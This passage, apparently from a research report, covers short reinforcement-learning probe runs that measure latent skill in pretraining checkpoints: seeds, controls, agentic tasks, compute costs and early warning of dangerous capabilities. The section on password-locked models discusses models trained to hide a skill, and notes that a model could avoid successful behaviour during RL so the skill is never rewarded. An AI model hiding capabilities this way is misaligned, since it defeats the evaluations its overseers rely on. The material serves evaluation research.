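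Reporting only the best run can mislead, because the best of eight runs will tend to score higher than the best of four even if nothing else differs. Mao and colleagues' comparison of two checkpoints with equal starting scores relies on the best run from each. The best run does show what a checkpoint can reach. For ranking checkpoints, it is safer to use the same number of seeds for each and report every result, although each extra seed requires another full run.

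### Models that hide a known skill

No one knows an ordinary checkpoint's true skill level, so a failed run could mean either that the skill is absent or that RL failed to bring it out. Some researchers have solved this problem by building models that they know have a particular skill.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password gives the true level, so a tester can calculate how much of the hidden skill a method recovers:

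share recovered = (score after training − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after RL without the password, RL has recovered 80% of the hidden skill.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a few good written solutions often recovered the skill completely. RL, which had only a score for each attempt, often worked too, but less dependably. It probably worked partly because a model imitating a weaker one still solves some problems, and RL can build on those.

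Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden skill harder to recover in *The Elicitation Game*. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built some with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when the password is missing. Careful prompting could still bring out the skill on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could do so on a programming task. They recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, which supports training a model to test it, though not RL in particular.

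Clay and colleagues found that RL can fail to restore a behavior that a model has been trained not to produce. They trained several models to avoid the film quotation from their toy task until the models produced it in none of 10,000 attempts. The rate was still zero after RL that rewarded only the exact quotation. Without the earlier training to avoid the quotation, the same RL had brought one of these models, Qwen2-7B, to a rate of 99.9%.

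They then suppressed the correct answer to the AIME problem. Even RL with partial credit left the success rate at zero, although the model earned increasing credit for intermediate steps. A tester who looked only at final answers would have missed this recovery. But these models had no password, so it's uncertain how much of the original skill survived the suppression.

Researchers trained all these models to hide a skill. A pretraining checkpoint usually fails to show a skill for more ordinary reasons, such as continuing a worksheet instead of solving it, and RL may overcome those more easily than trained hiding. In principle, a model could also keep a skill hidden by avoiding the successful behaviour during RL, so RL never rewards that behaviour.

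### Telling the causes apart

| Observation | Possible causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain on a multiple-choice test | Better answers, or answers in a place where the program looks | Score the same outputs again with a program that reads both the box and the text |
| Large gain from a very low start | Latent skill, or a prompt that suited the base model badly | Try several prompts on the starting checkpoint, including one with no template |
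| Large gain with correct rewards | Information in the rewards, or a useful habit that almost any training strengthens | Repeat the run with random rewards and several seeds |
| High score on an old benchmark | Skill, or memory of the problems | Ask the model to complete shortened problems, then test it on new ones |
| Correct answers after long reasoning | Useful reasoning, or a direct method with reasoning added for show | Train another copy to answer immediately and compare the scores |
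| Flat score and almost no rewards | No skill, or training problems that are too hard | Draw many attempts before RL, then add easier problems |
| Flat score and many unfinished attempts | No skill, a tight length limit, or repetition | Raise the limit, change the prompt and count the attempts that finish |
| Flat score and nearly identical attempts | No skill, or too little variety for RL to find a better method | Measure entropy and pass@k before the run |
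| Training reward rises but the test score doesn't | Memorised answers, rewards for format, or an unlucky seed | Track correctness on held-out problems and repeat with other seeds |
| Two checkpoints differ after one run each | A real difference, or chance | Run the same number of seeds on both and compare all the results |

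## Do these runs reveal agentic skill?

Short RL runs can show that a base model can learn to use a simple tool, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. They are much weaker evidence of agentic skill, the ability to complete a task over many steps by using tools and responding to the feedback. To fix a software bug, for example, an agent may have to find the right files, edit them, run the tests, read the errors and try again dozens of times. The clearest results from base models involve only a few tool calls per problem, while the 2026 results on long software tasks come from models that could already work as agents.

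### Why long tasks are harder to test on

In mathematics, a base model can earn a reward just by writing text that ends with the right number. An agent must also write its tool calls in a format that the harness can read. The harness is the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. If a base model gets the format wrong, it gets no feedback on whether its plan would have worked.

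*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems with tests to check the solutions. Five of the models solved none, including the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose finished version solves 80.6%. The sixth, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B-Base, solved 20.2%, although three of the other five have better finished versions than it does. Yu and colleagues think its lead reflects familiarity with the format of agent interactions more than coding ability. A short RL run on these tasks would probably have given the other five almost no rewards to learn from, so it would have ranked them no better than testing them without training did.

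Errors also accumulate over a long task, as they do over the critical choices in a mathematics problem. The table below assumes that a task has 20 independent steps and that a single mistake makes the attempt fail.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Groups of 8 attempts with a signal | Average information per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 97% | 0.94 bits |
| 85% | 3.9% | 27% | 0.24 bits |
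| 70% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 0.01 bits |

The last column uses the standard formula for the entropy of a pass-or-fail result with success rate p, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time.

A model that gets 70% of the steps right has considerable skill, but on this test it scores almost the same as a model with none. The example is too pessimistic in one way, because a real agent can often repair a mistake. If the 70% model noticed and fixed half of its errors, its effective rate would be 85% per step and it would finish nearly 50 times as many tasks. Habits like checking and backtracking therefore matter even more here than in mathematics.

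### How much can one attempt teach?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL on long tasks gives a model very little information to learn from. He estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit, and only at the end of the attempt, so an agent that writes a million tokens to finish a task gets at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord suspects that RL therefore builds narrow skills that transfer less to other tasks. If so, a probe run on one kind of agentic task would be a poor guide to a model's skill at other kinds.

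Ord points out some limits to this argument. Partial credit can provide more than 1 bit, though a model may not be able to use many more. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike the exact wording of a hasty web forum comment. Another reply is that developers can train a model on the text of its successful attempts, which carries far more information than the rewards used to select them.

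The most important defense of probe runs is that RL may mostly bring out skills that the model already learned in pretraining. *Bits That Count* found that bringing out a skill takes far less information than teaching one. A short run with few bits of reward can't teach much from scratch, so a large gain is good evidence that the model already had most of the skill. A small gain doesn't show that the skill was missing.

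Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, also accepts that the early gains from RL took little compute, because developers began with so little of it. Using OpenAI's published curves, Ord estimates that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. That is a serious problem for developers planning ever longer runs, but a probe run stops while gains from RL still take little compute.

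### Learning to search

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions with a search engine. It started from both base and instruction-tuned versions and rewarded only final answers that exactly matched the correct one.

The models had a good deal of help. The prompt explained which tags to put around a search query and an answer. Whenever the model wrote a query, the software paused generation and inserted three passages from Wikipedia. If the model wrote neither a query nor an answer, the software added a note saying that the action was wrong and the model should rethink. Each attempt allowed at most four actions.

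After up to 500 training steps, the average scores on seven sets of questions were:

| Starting model | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 30.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 32.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 43.1% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 38.5% | 39.6% |

The same 7-billion-parameter base model reached only 27.6% after RL without a search engine, so the model trained with search had clearly learned to use it well. It's harder to tell how much of this skill was latent before training. Jin and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models without RL, because the base models failed to follow instructions.

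During the first 100 steps of PPO, the 7-billion-parameter base model's answers became shorter and its reward rose only slightly. It then began to search often, and its reward rose much more. The instruction-tuned models started with higher rewards and improved faster, but the base models eventually earned similar training rewards. A 100-step probe run would therefore have mostly measured how quickly each model adapted to the format.

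Which 7-billion-parameter model is the better starting point also depends on whether the run uses PPO or GRPO. GRPO was less stable, and when a run collapsed, Jin and colleagues went back to an earlier checkpoint, which may explain some of the difference. The choice of which tokens to train on mattered just as much. Normally they trained the model only on the tokens it had written. When they also trained it on the retrieved passages, the base model's score after PPO was 34.3% instead of 43.1%.

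### Learning to run code

In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-Math base models connected to a Python interpreter. They prompted the model to combine reasoning with programs and, by default, let it run one program per answer. Within 100 steps, the share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80%. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, about 14 points (roughly four of the 30 problems) higher than in a run without the interpreter.

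Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python even when it had no way to run it. RL probably strengthened this existing tendency, which became more useful once the code could run, rather than quickly teaching the model to use a new tool.

*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) is a better test because it started from Qwen2.5 base models that don't specialise in mathematics. The models received no examples of tool use. During training, the share of answers with code fell at first and then rose well above its starting level. With PPO, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks when it could make up to 20 calls to a code interpreter, compared with 22.7% for a copy trained without the interpreter. Both scored about 80% on MATH500, so the gain came from the harder competition benchmarks.

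This learning took hundreds of steps. At 7 billion parameters, the faster of the two algorithms took about 400 steps to come close to its best score, and PPO took more than 700. Anyone who ended a probe run during the early dip could have concluded that the model was learning to avoid the tool.

Even with 20 calls available, the model ran only one program in more than 90% of the correct answers that used code. In effect, it had learned when to use a calculator rather than how to carry out a long task. Li and colleagues also found that a second call raised their smaller model's average score by only about 2 points and lengthened each training step from 237 to 288 seconds.

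*ReTool* (2025) trains the model on examples of tool use before RL. This helps a model that rarely makes valid tool calls, but the final score then depends partly on the examples.

### Software and terminal tasks

For long software tasks, developers often train the model on examples first. *SWE-Master* (2026) lists several agents built on Qwen2.5 base models, including SWE-Fixer-72B, Kimi-Dev-72B and daVinci-Dev-32B. All three had supervised fine-tuning, and daVinci-Dev also had mid-training.

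A fairly short RL run can produce large gains when the model is already a capable agent. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a finished coding model with a trillion parameters, for 108 steps on 1,700 tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks that an attempt passed, or zero if the attempt broke anything that had worked before. An attempt that passed 3 of 12 checks would earn 0.25, so the rewards could still separate better attempts from worse ones when a whole group failed.

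| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing problems across several files | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Adding features to existing projects | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Marathon | Building complete systems over several hours | 5% | 25% |

On SWE-Marathon, the model went from 1 success out of 20 before training to 5 after, and the trained model was run only once on each benchmark. The researchers also work for Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks. Still, the model improved on all six benchmarks they tried, including two that used harnesses it had not trained with.

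These results fit the idea that RL brings out existing skill. Before training, the median failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. The RL run used about 13,800 attempts. If each had been scored only as a pass or fail, the rewards would have carried at most 13,800 bits, equivalent to about 4,600 tokens of text by Ord's estimate. Even 10 bits per attempt would be equivalent to only 46,000 tokens, far too few to teach software engineering. But this model already came close to finishing most tasks, which makes it a very different starting point from a base model that can't make a valid tool call.

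A much shorter run had almost no effect. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, compared two versions of a Nemotron model from NVIDIA, one with mid-training on software data and agent records and one without. After giving both the same 100 billion tokens of SFT, they ran 20 steps of GRPO on tasks from 14 environments, including tool use, programming and reasoning. The scores on SWE-bench Verified hardly moved:

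| Model | After SFT | RL step 10 | RL step 15 | RL step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mid-training | 61.2% | 60.4% | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| With mid-training | 63.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% | 63.0% |

Singhal and colleagues call 20 steps too short to measure a gain from RL. They only wanted to check whether the mid-trained model would keep its lead, and it did. But it already led before RL, so the run showed nothing new about which model was better. The changes are also small compared with the noise. In an earlier evaluation, the model without mid-training scored 59.7% after the same SFT.

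The flat result wasn't due to a lack of attempts, since the 20 steps used about 82,000, nearly six times as many as the run by Mehta and colleagues. But Singhal and colleagues updated the weights only 20 times, compared with 216 in the other run. Their model averaged only about 5,000 tokens per attempt, which suggests that most of the training tasks were short. The experiment also used one random seed and a starting model that had already been through extensive SFT, so it provides little evidence about what direct RL would reveal in a base model.

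### What mid-training on agent records changes

The mid-training itself had a much clearer effect. The mixture was mainly proposed code changes, whole repositories and ordinary pretraining text. About 10% was agent records, which show a model's actions and the results its tools returned. This mid-training was meant to prepare a model for agentic work, whereas *OctoThinker*'s prepared Llama for RL on mathematics.

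Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of the records by also training a version without them. After 100 billion tokens of mid-training and the same SFT, the scores on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Mid-training | Usual harness | Average over six harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 48.1% |
| Without agent records | 60.5% | 49.9% |
| With agent records | 63.5% | 59.8% |

The full mixture added 3.8 points in the usual harness but 19.0 in the one made for OpenAI's Codex. Much of what the model learned was therefore how to work with different tools and formats. It also seems to have learned to use less context. In the longest run, on 500 billion tokens, mid-training cut context-overflow failures on SWE-Bench Pro from 91 to 13 out of 2,193 attempts.

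These improvements help anyone using the agent. But agent records added to the training data between two checkpoints can distort a comparison, as worked solutions can in mathematics. The later checkpoint may do far better after a probe run mainly because it makes valid tool calls.

Yu and colleagues evaluate a base model by having it take over partway through a stronger agent's successful attempt, so it doesn't have to operate the tools from the beginning. They replay the attempt and run the tests to find the first edit that solves the problem, and the base model takes over just before that edit. By this point, its context contains many correctly formatted tool calls, and the stronger agent has done most of the searching.

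Ten base models each had 32 tries per problem to finish a task from just before the solution. Their success rates ranked them in nearly the same order as their finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified (a rank correlation of 0.95). The probability each model gave to the successful edit ranked them about as well (0.96) and needed no sampling. But finishing a task from that point is much easier than carrying out the whole task alone.

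Singhal and colleagues tried the probability measure on their own models. It improved with mid-training, but it didn't track results after SFT closely enough to help them choose between mid-training recipes. This is compatible with the finding on the ten finished models, because those models' scores ranged from 38.8% to 80.6%, while mid-training recipes for one model often differ by only a few points. To choose between recipes, they relied on a shorter SFT run of 33 billion tokens.

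The same starting points could make probe runs more useful. If RL began each attempt shortly before the decisive edit, a base model would be more likely to earn some rewards. The tester could then move the starting point back to see how much of the task the model can learn.

### Do results in mathematics carry over?

Results from short runs on reasoning tasks probably carry over to agentic tasks to some extent, but not enough to replace a test on agentic tasks. Planning and catching its own mistakes help a model on both kinds of task. Mehta and colleagues cite work by Huan and colleagues, who found that RL on mathematics transfers to other domains better than SFT on the same problems. That is encouraging, but mathematics problems don't usually require a model to keep track of files it has changed or recover from a failed command.

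The habits needed to work through long tasks may transfer more easily. Mehta's group reports that training a model on office tasks that involved many tools, but no software tasks, raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%.

Even training on software repair may transfer poorly to agentic work if the model doesn't act as an agent during training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes RL on code repair in which the model writes a fix without working as an agent. Training typically levelled off within 40 to 50 steps. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 41.9% to 44.3% when it was tested without working as an agent, but only from 49.8% to 50.8% when it worked as one, a change that could easily be noise.

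Short programming tests are also unreliable predictors of agentic skill. Among the ten base models that Yu and colleagues compared, scores on HumanEval had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation was 0.09 for MBPP, another set of short programming problems, but 0.83 for completing code that depends on other files. One reason for the poor results is that the models' MBPP scores were close together, between 67% and 86%, and a probe run on such easy problems would push them even closer.

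Mathematical skill can appear to fall as agentic skill rises. Singhal and colleagues chose a high learning rate for mid-training their smaller model because it favoured agentic gains. After 100 billion tokens at that rate, the model's MATH-500 score had fallen from 79.7% to 61.7%. At a fifth of the rate it fell only to 78.8%, but the agentic gains after SFT were smaller in early runs. The model may have lost mathematical skill, or it may just have become harder to prompt. A probe run in mathematics could help distinguish these explanations, but it wouldn't have predicted that the model would become a better agent.

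## How would one run these tests across a training run, and at what cost?

A developer could do probe runs on about twenty checkpoints, using several random seeds for each. For a model with 7 billion parameters pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, running five kinds of task with three seeds each would add about 4% to the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining, or about 13% with controls and preparation. Chip time would rise by a larger percentage, and one family of long agentic tasks could take almost as much chip time as pretraining.

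No one has published a series like this. Most of the choices below have some published support, but the number of checkpoints, the length of the runs and how the parts fit together are untested judgements.

### Choosing and preparing the checkpoints

Shen and colleagues found that the gain from RL rises with the logarithm of pretraining tokens, so it makes sense to double the token count between checkpoints. Ten checkpoints spaced this way cover 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The other ten are most useful just before and just after changes in the training data. If the score jumps between two such checkpoints, the new data is probably the reason, since little else has changed.

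The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, complicates comparisons between checkpoints. Developers usually keep it high for most of pretraining and lower it towards the end, which lets the weights settle and quickly improves the model. A checkpoint from the middle of the run therefore looks worse than it would if the run had been planned to end there. In their mathematics series, Shen and colleagues copied the model at each of 14 points and trained each copy on 5 billion more tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero, before they started SFT and RL. Bansal and colleagues don't describe a step like this. Their learning rate fell gradually to a tenth of its peak, so their later checkpoints may owe part of their advantage to the lower rate.

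Lowering the rate also means training the checkpoint further. Shen and colleagues' earliest checkpoint had seen 10 billion tokens, and the preparation added half as many again. A developer could limit the effect of this extra training by using the ordinary pretraining mixture and adding at most 5% of the tokens seen so far. It would also be worth preparing three or four checkpoints first to see whether lowering the rate changes their order.

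### One recipe or many

Tuning the recipe separately for each checkpoint would show each at its best, but it takes many more runs and gives some checkpoints more chances at a lucky result. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) tried seven learning rates for each update size, and doing that for every checkpoint would take seven times as many runs. A reasonable compromise is to tune on an early, a middle and a late checkpoint, pick one setting that works acceptably on all three, and fix it before running the rest.

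The kind of weight update also affects how well one recipe suits every checkpoint. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

B has only r columns and A only r rows, where r is the rank, and α is a fixed scale. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a full update trains 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 update trains 8,192.

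In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reported that LoRA matched full updates in RL on mathematics even at rank 1, including on the Llama-3.1-8B base model. It suggests this is because RL supplies very little information to store. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 update to this model has about 3 million parameters. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full updates, so using a single rate is less likely to handicap some of the checkpoints. The best rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full updates, and perhaps 15 times for runs of under about 100 steps, though the lab calls the evidence for the second figure anecdotal.

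A higher rank isn't necessarily safer. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) applied direct RL to Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems. The model reached 76–79% with ranks from 1 to 32 and 73.1% with rank 64, but only 4.7% with rank 128. Thinking Machines Lab had kept the learning rate constant, but when Kazakov and Javat did so at their batch size, every method they tried collapsed. Ranks up to 32 worked in both studies, but a developer should test the learning-rate schedule before starting the series.

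LoRA also saves memory. Fully fine-tuning even a 7-billion-parameter model can take more than 100 gigabytes, according to *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026). With LoRA, one server can hold a single copy of a checkpoint and sample from it with any of many small corrections applied, so all of that checkpoint's runs could share the copy.

Morris and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91% by training just 13 parameters. Those parameters take up 208 bits, which is too little to hold much new mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the skill or remembered similar problems. Such small updates would be a good test of latent capability, but they seem to work less well on base models. On a set of mathematics benchmarks, training 196 parameters achieved 87% of the gain from full training for the instruction-tuned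 model, but only 29% for the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ordinary LoRA is therefore the safer choice for testing a series of checkpoints.

### Tasks, steps and seeds

The five task families could be mathematics, programming, generated logic puzzles, answering questions with a search tool, and short command-line tasks. Each needs several levels of difficulty to suit both early and late checkpoints. Every checkpoint trains on the same mixture, and the developer reports the results for each level separately.

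Kazakov and Javat trained three base models only on hard problems, and two of them, including Llama-3.1-8B, stayed below 4%. They suggest that the amount of pretraining may explain this, since Qwen3-8B had received more than twice as much. Problem difficulty is a simpler explanation, because Thinking Machines Lab successfully trained the same Llama model on easier problems from GSM8K and MATH.

A run of 100 steps, with 128 problems per step and 8 attempts at each, is a budget choice, not a known threshold. Some models show little progress by then, so the developer should also run three checkpoints for 1,000 steps to see whether the early ranking lasts. The developer could instead limit each run by time, as *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) did, with 40 hours for 8-billion-parameter models and 20 hours for 4-billion-parameter ones. In a checkpoint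 series, a checkpoint that writes longer answers would get fewer steps under a time limit and more computing under a step limit. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the same 5,000 steps took about 10 hours from one version of a model and 13 from another. A step limit is easier to reproduce, but the developer should also record the tokens used.

The number of seeds depends on how much results vary between them. If that variation has a standard deviation of σ points, the number of seeds per checkpoint needed to detect a difference of δ points is roughly

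n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

With σ = 5, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level takes 16 seeds per checkpoint. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 100 seeds per checkpoint.

Published runs often vary less than that. *DAGent* (2026) reports standard deviations below 1.6 points across three seeds, and *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found a spread of about 1.6 to 2.0 points among three nearly identical runs. At σ = 1.6, three seeds are enough to detect a difference of about 4 points. But neither project started from an early pretraining checkpoint, where Bansal and colleagues saw some seeds succeed and others fail.

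Three seeds can also agree by luck. In *CRAX* (2026), which trained simulated-control agents rather than language models, the first three runs on some tasks gave a narrow estimate that the next 17 contradicted. The developer should therefore run at least three seeds, and more wherever seeds disagree or neighbouring checkpoints have similar scores.

The test set needs to be large too. In *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. But a larger test set doesn't remove the need for more seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

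### What to compare the runs with

| Comparison | What it can rule out | Cost relative to one RL run |
|---|---|---|
| Best of several prompts with demonstrations | RL revealed skill that no ordinary prompt would show | about 1% |
| Pass@64 before RL | RL was needed to rank the checkpoints | about 8% |
| RL that rewards only the answer format | The gain required rewards for correct answers | 100% |
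| RL with random rewards | The gain required informative rewards of any kind | 100% |
| Brief SFT on a fixed set of solutions | A flat RL run means that the checkpoint can't learn the task quickly | under 1% |

The first four comparisons test whether a gain means what it appears to mean. For example, if good prompting matches the score after RL, the run has revealed nothing new. If rewarding format produces a large gain, rewards for correctness weren't necessary, but the model may have learned more than where to put its answers.

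Brief SFT can help explain why an RL run failed. *WinDOM* (2026) tried direct RL on a 2-billion-parameter base model that had to locate items on a computer screen. Errors in the output format dominated the early rewards, and accuracy never passed 30%. Its best recipe used brief SFT before RL. If brief SFT raises a checkpoint's score and RL doesn't, the checkpoint is capable of the task, although the written solutions may have taught it some of the skill.

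Adding format and random rewards at every checkpoint would triple the number of RL runs. Using them at only four checkpoints, including one before and one after the start of mid-training, would take 120 runs instead of 600.

### The arithmetic

One run generates 100 × 128 × 8 attempts. At 2,000 tokens each, that is about 205 million tokens. By Shen and colleagues' accounting, generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6. (A penalty for drifting from the starting model adds 2 more, because the starting model also has to process each token.) For 7 billion parameters, the run therefore takes

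8 × 7 billion × 205 million ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Pretraining takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, or 8.4 × 10²² operations for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. One short reinforcement-learning run takes about 0.014% of that. Compute for both grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so this share is the same for a larger model with the same token counts. If the model were pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, the share would be a tenth as large.

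| Part of the series | Amount | Share of pretraining arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 20 checkpoints × 5 task families × 3 seeds | 300 runs | 4.1% |
| Format and random rewards at 4 checkpoints | 120 runs | 1.6% |
| 1,000-step runs at 3 checkpoints, one seed per family | equal to 150 short runs | 2.0% |
| Pass@64 on 500 problems per family at every checkpoint | 100 tests | 0.1% |
| Lowering the learning rate over 5 billion tokens at every checkpoint | 100 billion tokens | 5.0% |

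Preparing the checkpoints takes more arithmetic than the main RL runs, which is another reason to test first whether the preparation matters. LoRA reduces training from 6 operations to about 4 but doesn't reduce generation, so it saves about a quarter of each run's total arithmetic.

### Why the real cost is higher

RL uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining. The model generates each attempt one token at a time, and attempts finish at different times. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes chips sitting idle until the longest attempts finish. Software can start the next update without waiting, but the model then trains on attempts from an older version of itself.

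*RSIMed* (2026), which trained medical models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, measured about 325 hours on a B200 chip per 10²⁰ operations of RL. At that rate, one probe run takes about 37 GPU-hours, and the 300 runs in the main series take about 11,200. Pretraining takes about 58,000 GPU-hours if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for an H200. The main series therefore uses 19% as many GPU-hours as pretraining but only 4% as many operations, even though the B200 is the faster chip.

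Very small models can be even less efficient. Shen and colleagues' 160-hour run on a small chess model would have needed about 2,500 GPU-hours per 10²⁰ operations even if every attempt had reached the limit of 3,072 tokens.

The length of the attempts affects the amount of computation most. At 20,000 tokens per attempt instead of 2,000, the 300 runs would take 41% as much arithmetic as pretraining. This count leaves out a part of the computation that grows with the length of the text. *RSIMed* puts that part at under 2% for its own attempts, 10% at 33,000 tokens and 29% at 124,000.

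Agents also spend time waiting for tools. In *ReSum* (2025), a web-searching agent with 7 billion parameters needed 0.96 hours on eight GPUs for each GRPO step, with only 512 attempts per step. A run of 100 steps would take 768 GPU-hours, about 20 times as many as the mathematics run. Twenty checkpoints with three seeds each would take about 46,000 GPU-hours for this one task family, nearly four fifths of the estimate for pretraining. Such tasks are therefore practical at perhaps four checkpoints.

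The compute reported for other runs varies widely. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Countdown in six hours on a single workstation chip, using 256 attempts per step. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 GPU-hours for a production RL run of only 40 steps. That is 3% of the GPU time spent on a 974-billion-token phase of further pretraining, and the 763 hours exclude tests, retries and discarded runs.

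A developer with a smaller budget could measure loss and pass@64 at all twenty checkpoints but run RL from only six at first. With five task families and three seeds, this would take 90 runs, or about 3,400 GPU-hours at *RSIMed*'s rate. The developer could then add runs where two neighbouring checkpoints differ more after RL than one would expect from their loss and pass@64.

### Reading a series

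The figures below are invented. They show one level of mathematics problems at five checkpoints, and mid-training starts between the last two. The RL column lists all three seeds, and the format and random columns give averages.

| Pretraining tokens | Best prompt | Pass@64 before RL | After RL | Format reward | Random reward | Brief SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 0% | 3% | 0, 1, 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
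| 128 billion | 1% | 21% | 3, 4, 19% | 3% | 2% | 12% |
| 512 billion | 6% | 48% | 24, 26, 27% | 11% | 9% | 22% |
| 1 trillion | 7% | 50% | 34, 35, 37% | 12% | 10% | 25% |
| 2 trillion | 15% | 66% | 45, 46, 48% | 33% | 31% | 38% |

At 32 billion tokens the line is flat. A pass@64 of 3%, if spread evenly over the problems, means that the model succeeds about once in 2,000 attempts. With 128 groups of eight per step, about one group every two steps would contain a success, so RL had almost no successes to learn from. Brief SFT didn't help either, which makes it more likely that the skill is missing rather than hidden. The developer should look at the easier levels next. If the checkpoint improves on those, the recipe works and these problems are too hard for it.

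The three seeds at 128 billion tokens scored very differently, so their average of about 9% doesn't represent any of them. The run that reached 19% shows that the checkpoint can learn these problems, and the score after SFT supports this. How reliably RL brings out the skill is still unknown, because one success in three runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The developer should run at least five more seeds and report how many succeed. Rewards on held-out problems may show whether the weaker runs learned only the answer format.

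A result like the rise between 512 billion and 1 trillion tokens would justify running these tests. The two checkpoints score nearly the same with prompting and on pass@64, but the later one scores about 10 points higher after RL. The scores from different seeds don't overlap between the checkpoints, and RL with format or random rewards gives nearly the same scores at both. The pretraining between them evidently made the model better at learning from correct answers. The developer could extend both RL runs to see whether the gap lasts.

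The next rise is about as large but harder to interpret. After mid-training, the score with format rewards rises from 12% to 33%, and random rewards do almost as well. The final checkpoint can solve more problems after a short run, but most of its gain no longer depends on rewards for correct answers. The new training text may mainly have made existing skill easier to bring out. Before crediting mid-training with better reasoning, the developer should try more prompts on the 1-trillion-token checkpoint and test both checkpoints on newly written problems.

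## Could these runs warn of dangerous capabilities during frontier training?

A probe run on an unfinished model could give early warning of a dangerous capability, but it couldn't show that the finished model will be safe. If a checkpoint learns to attack well-defended computer systems within 100 steps of RL, its developer knows that longer training could make it at least that capable. If the checkpoint doesn't learn to do this, the finished model still may, after more pretraining and a much longer RL run.

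### Why test before training ends?

A model can do harm before its training is finished. During RL, developers let models run code and use tools, so a model with strong hacking skills could attack the company's own systems. Someone could also steal a checkpoint and continue training it. A checkpoint therefore needs strong security if a little RL would make it dangerous, even if it looks harmless when prompted.

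Safeguards also take time to build. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach "Critical", the company's top level of cybersecurity capability. After deciding on August 7, 2026 that this was possible, OpenAI had to move work on Astra into more isolated computing environments, and much of that work was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI also stopped RL on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned RL run, partly because of a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

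OpenAI confirmed the warning in *Path to Astra* on September 1. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A probe run during pretraining might have warned OpenAI sooner and given it more time to prepare.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. A probe run could supply some of the evidence, because it is a small version of the run the developer wants to justify.

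Pretraining loss is easier to track, but it gives a much vaguer warning and, as Kaplan objects, leaves out RL. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### What the safety frameworks ask for

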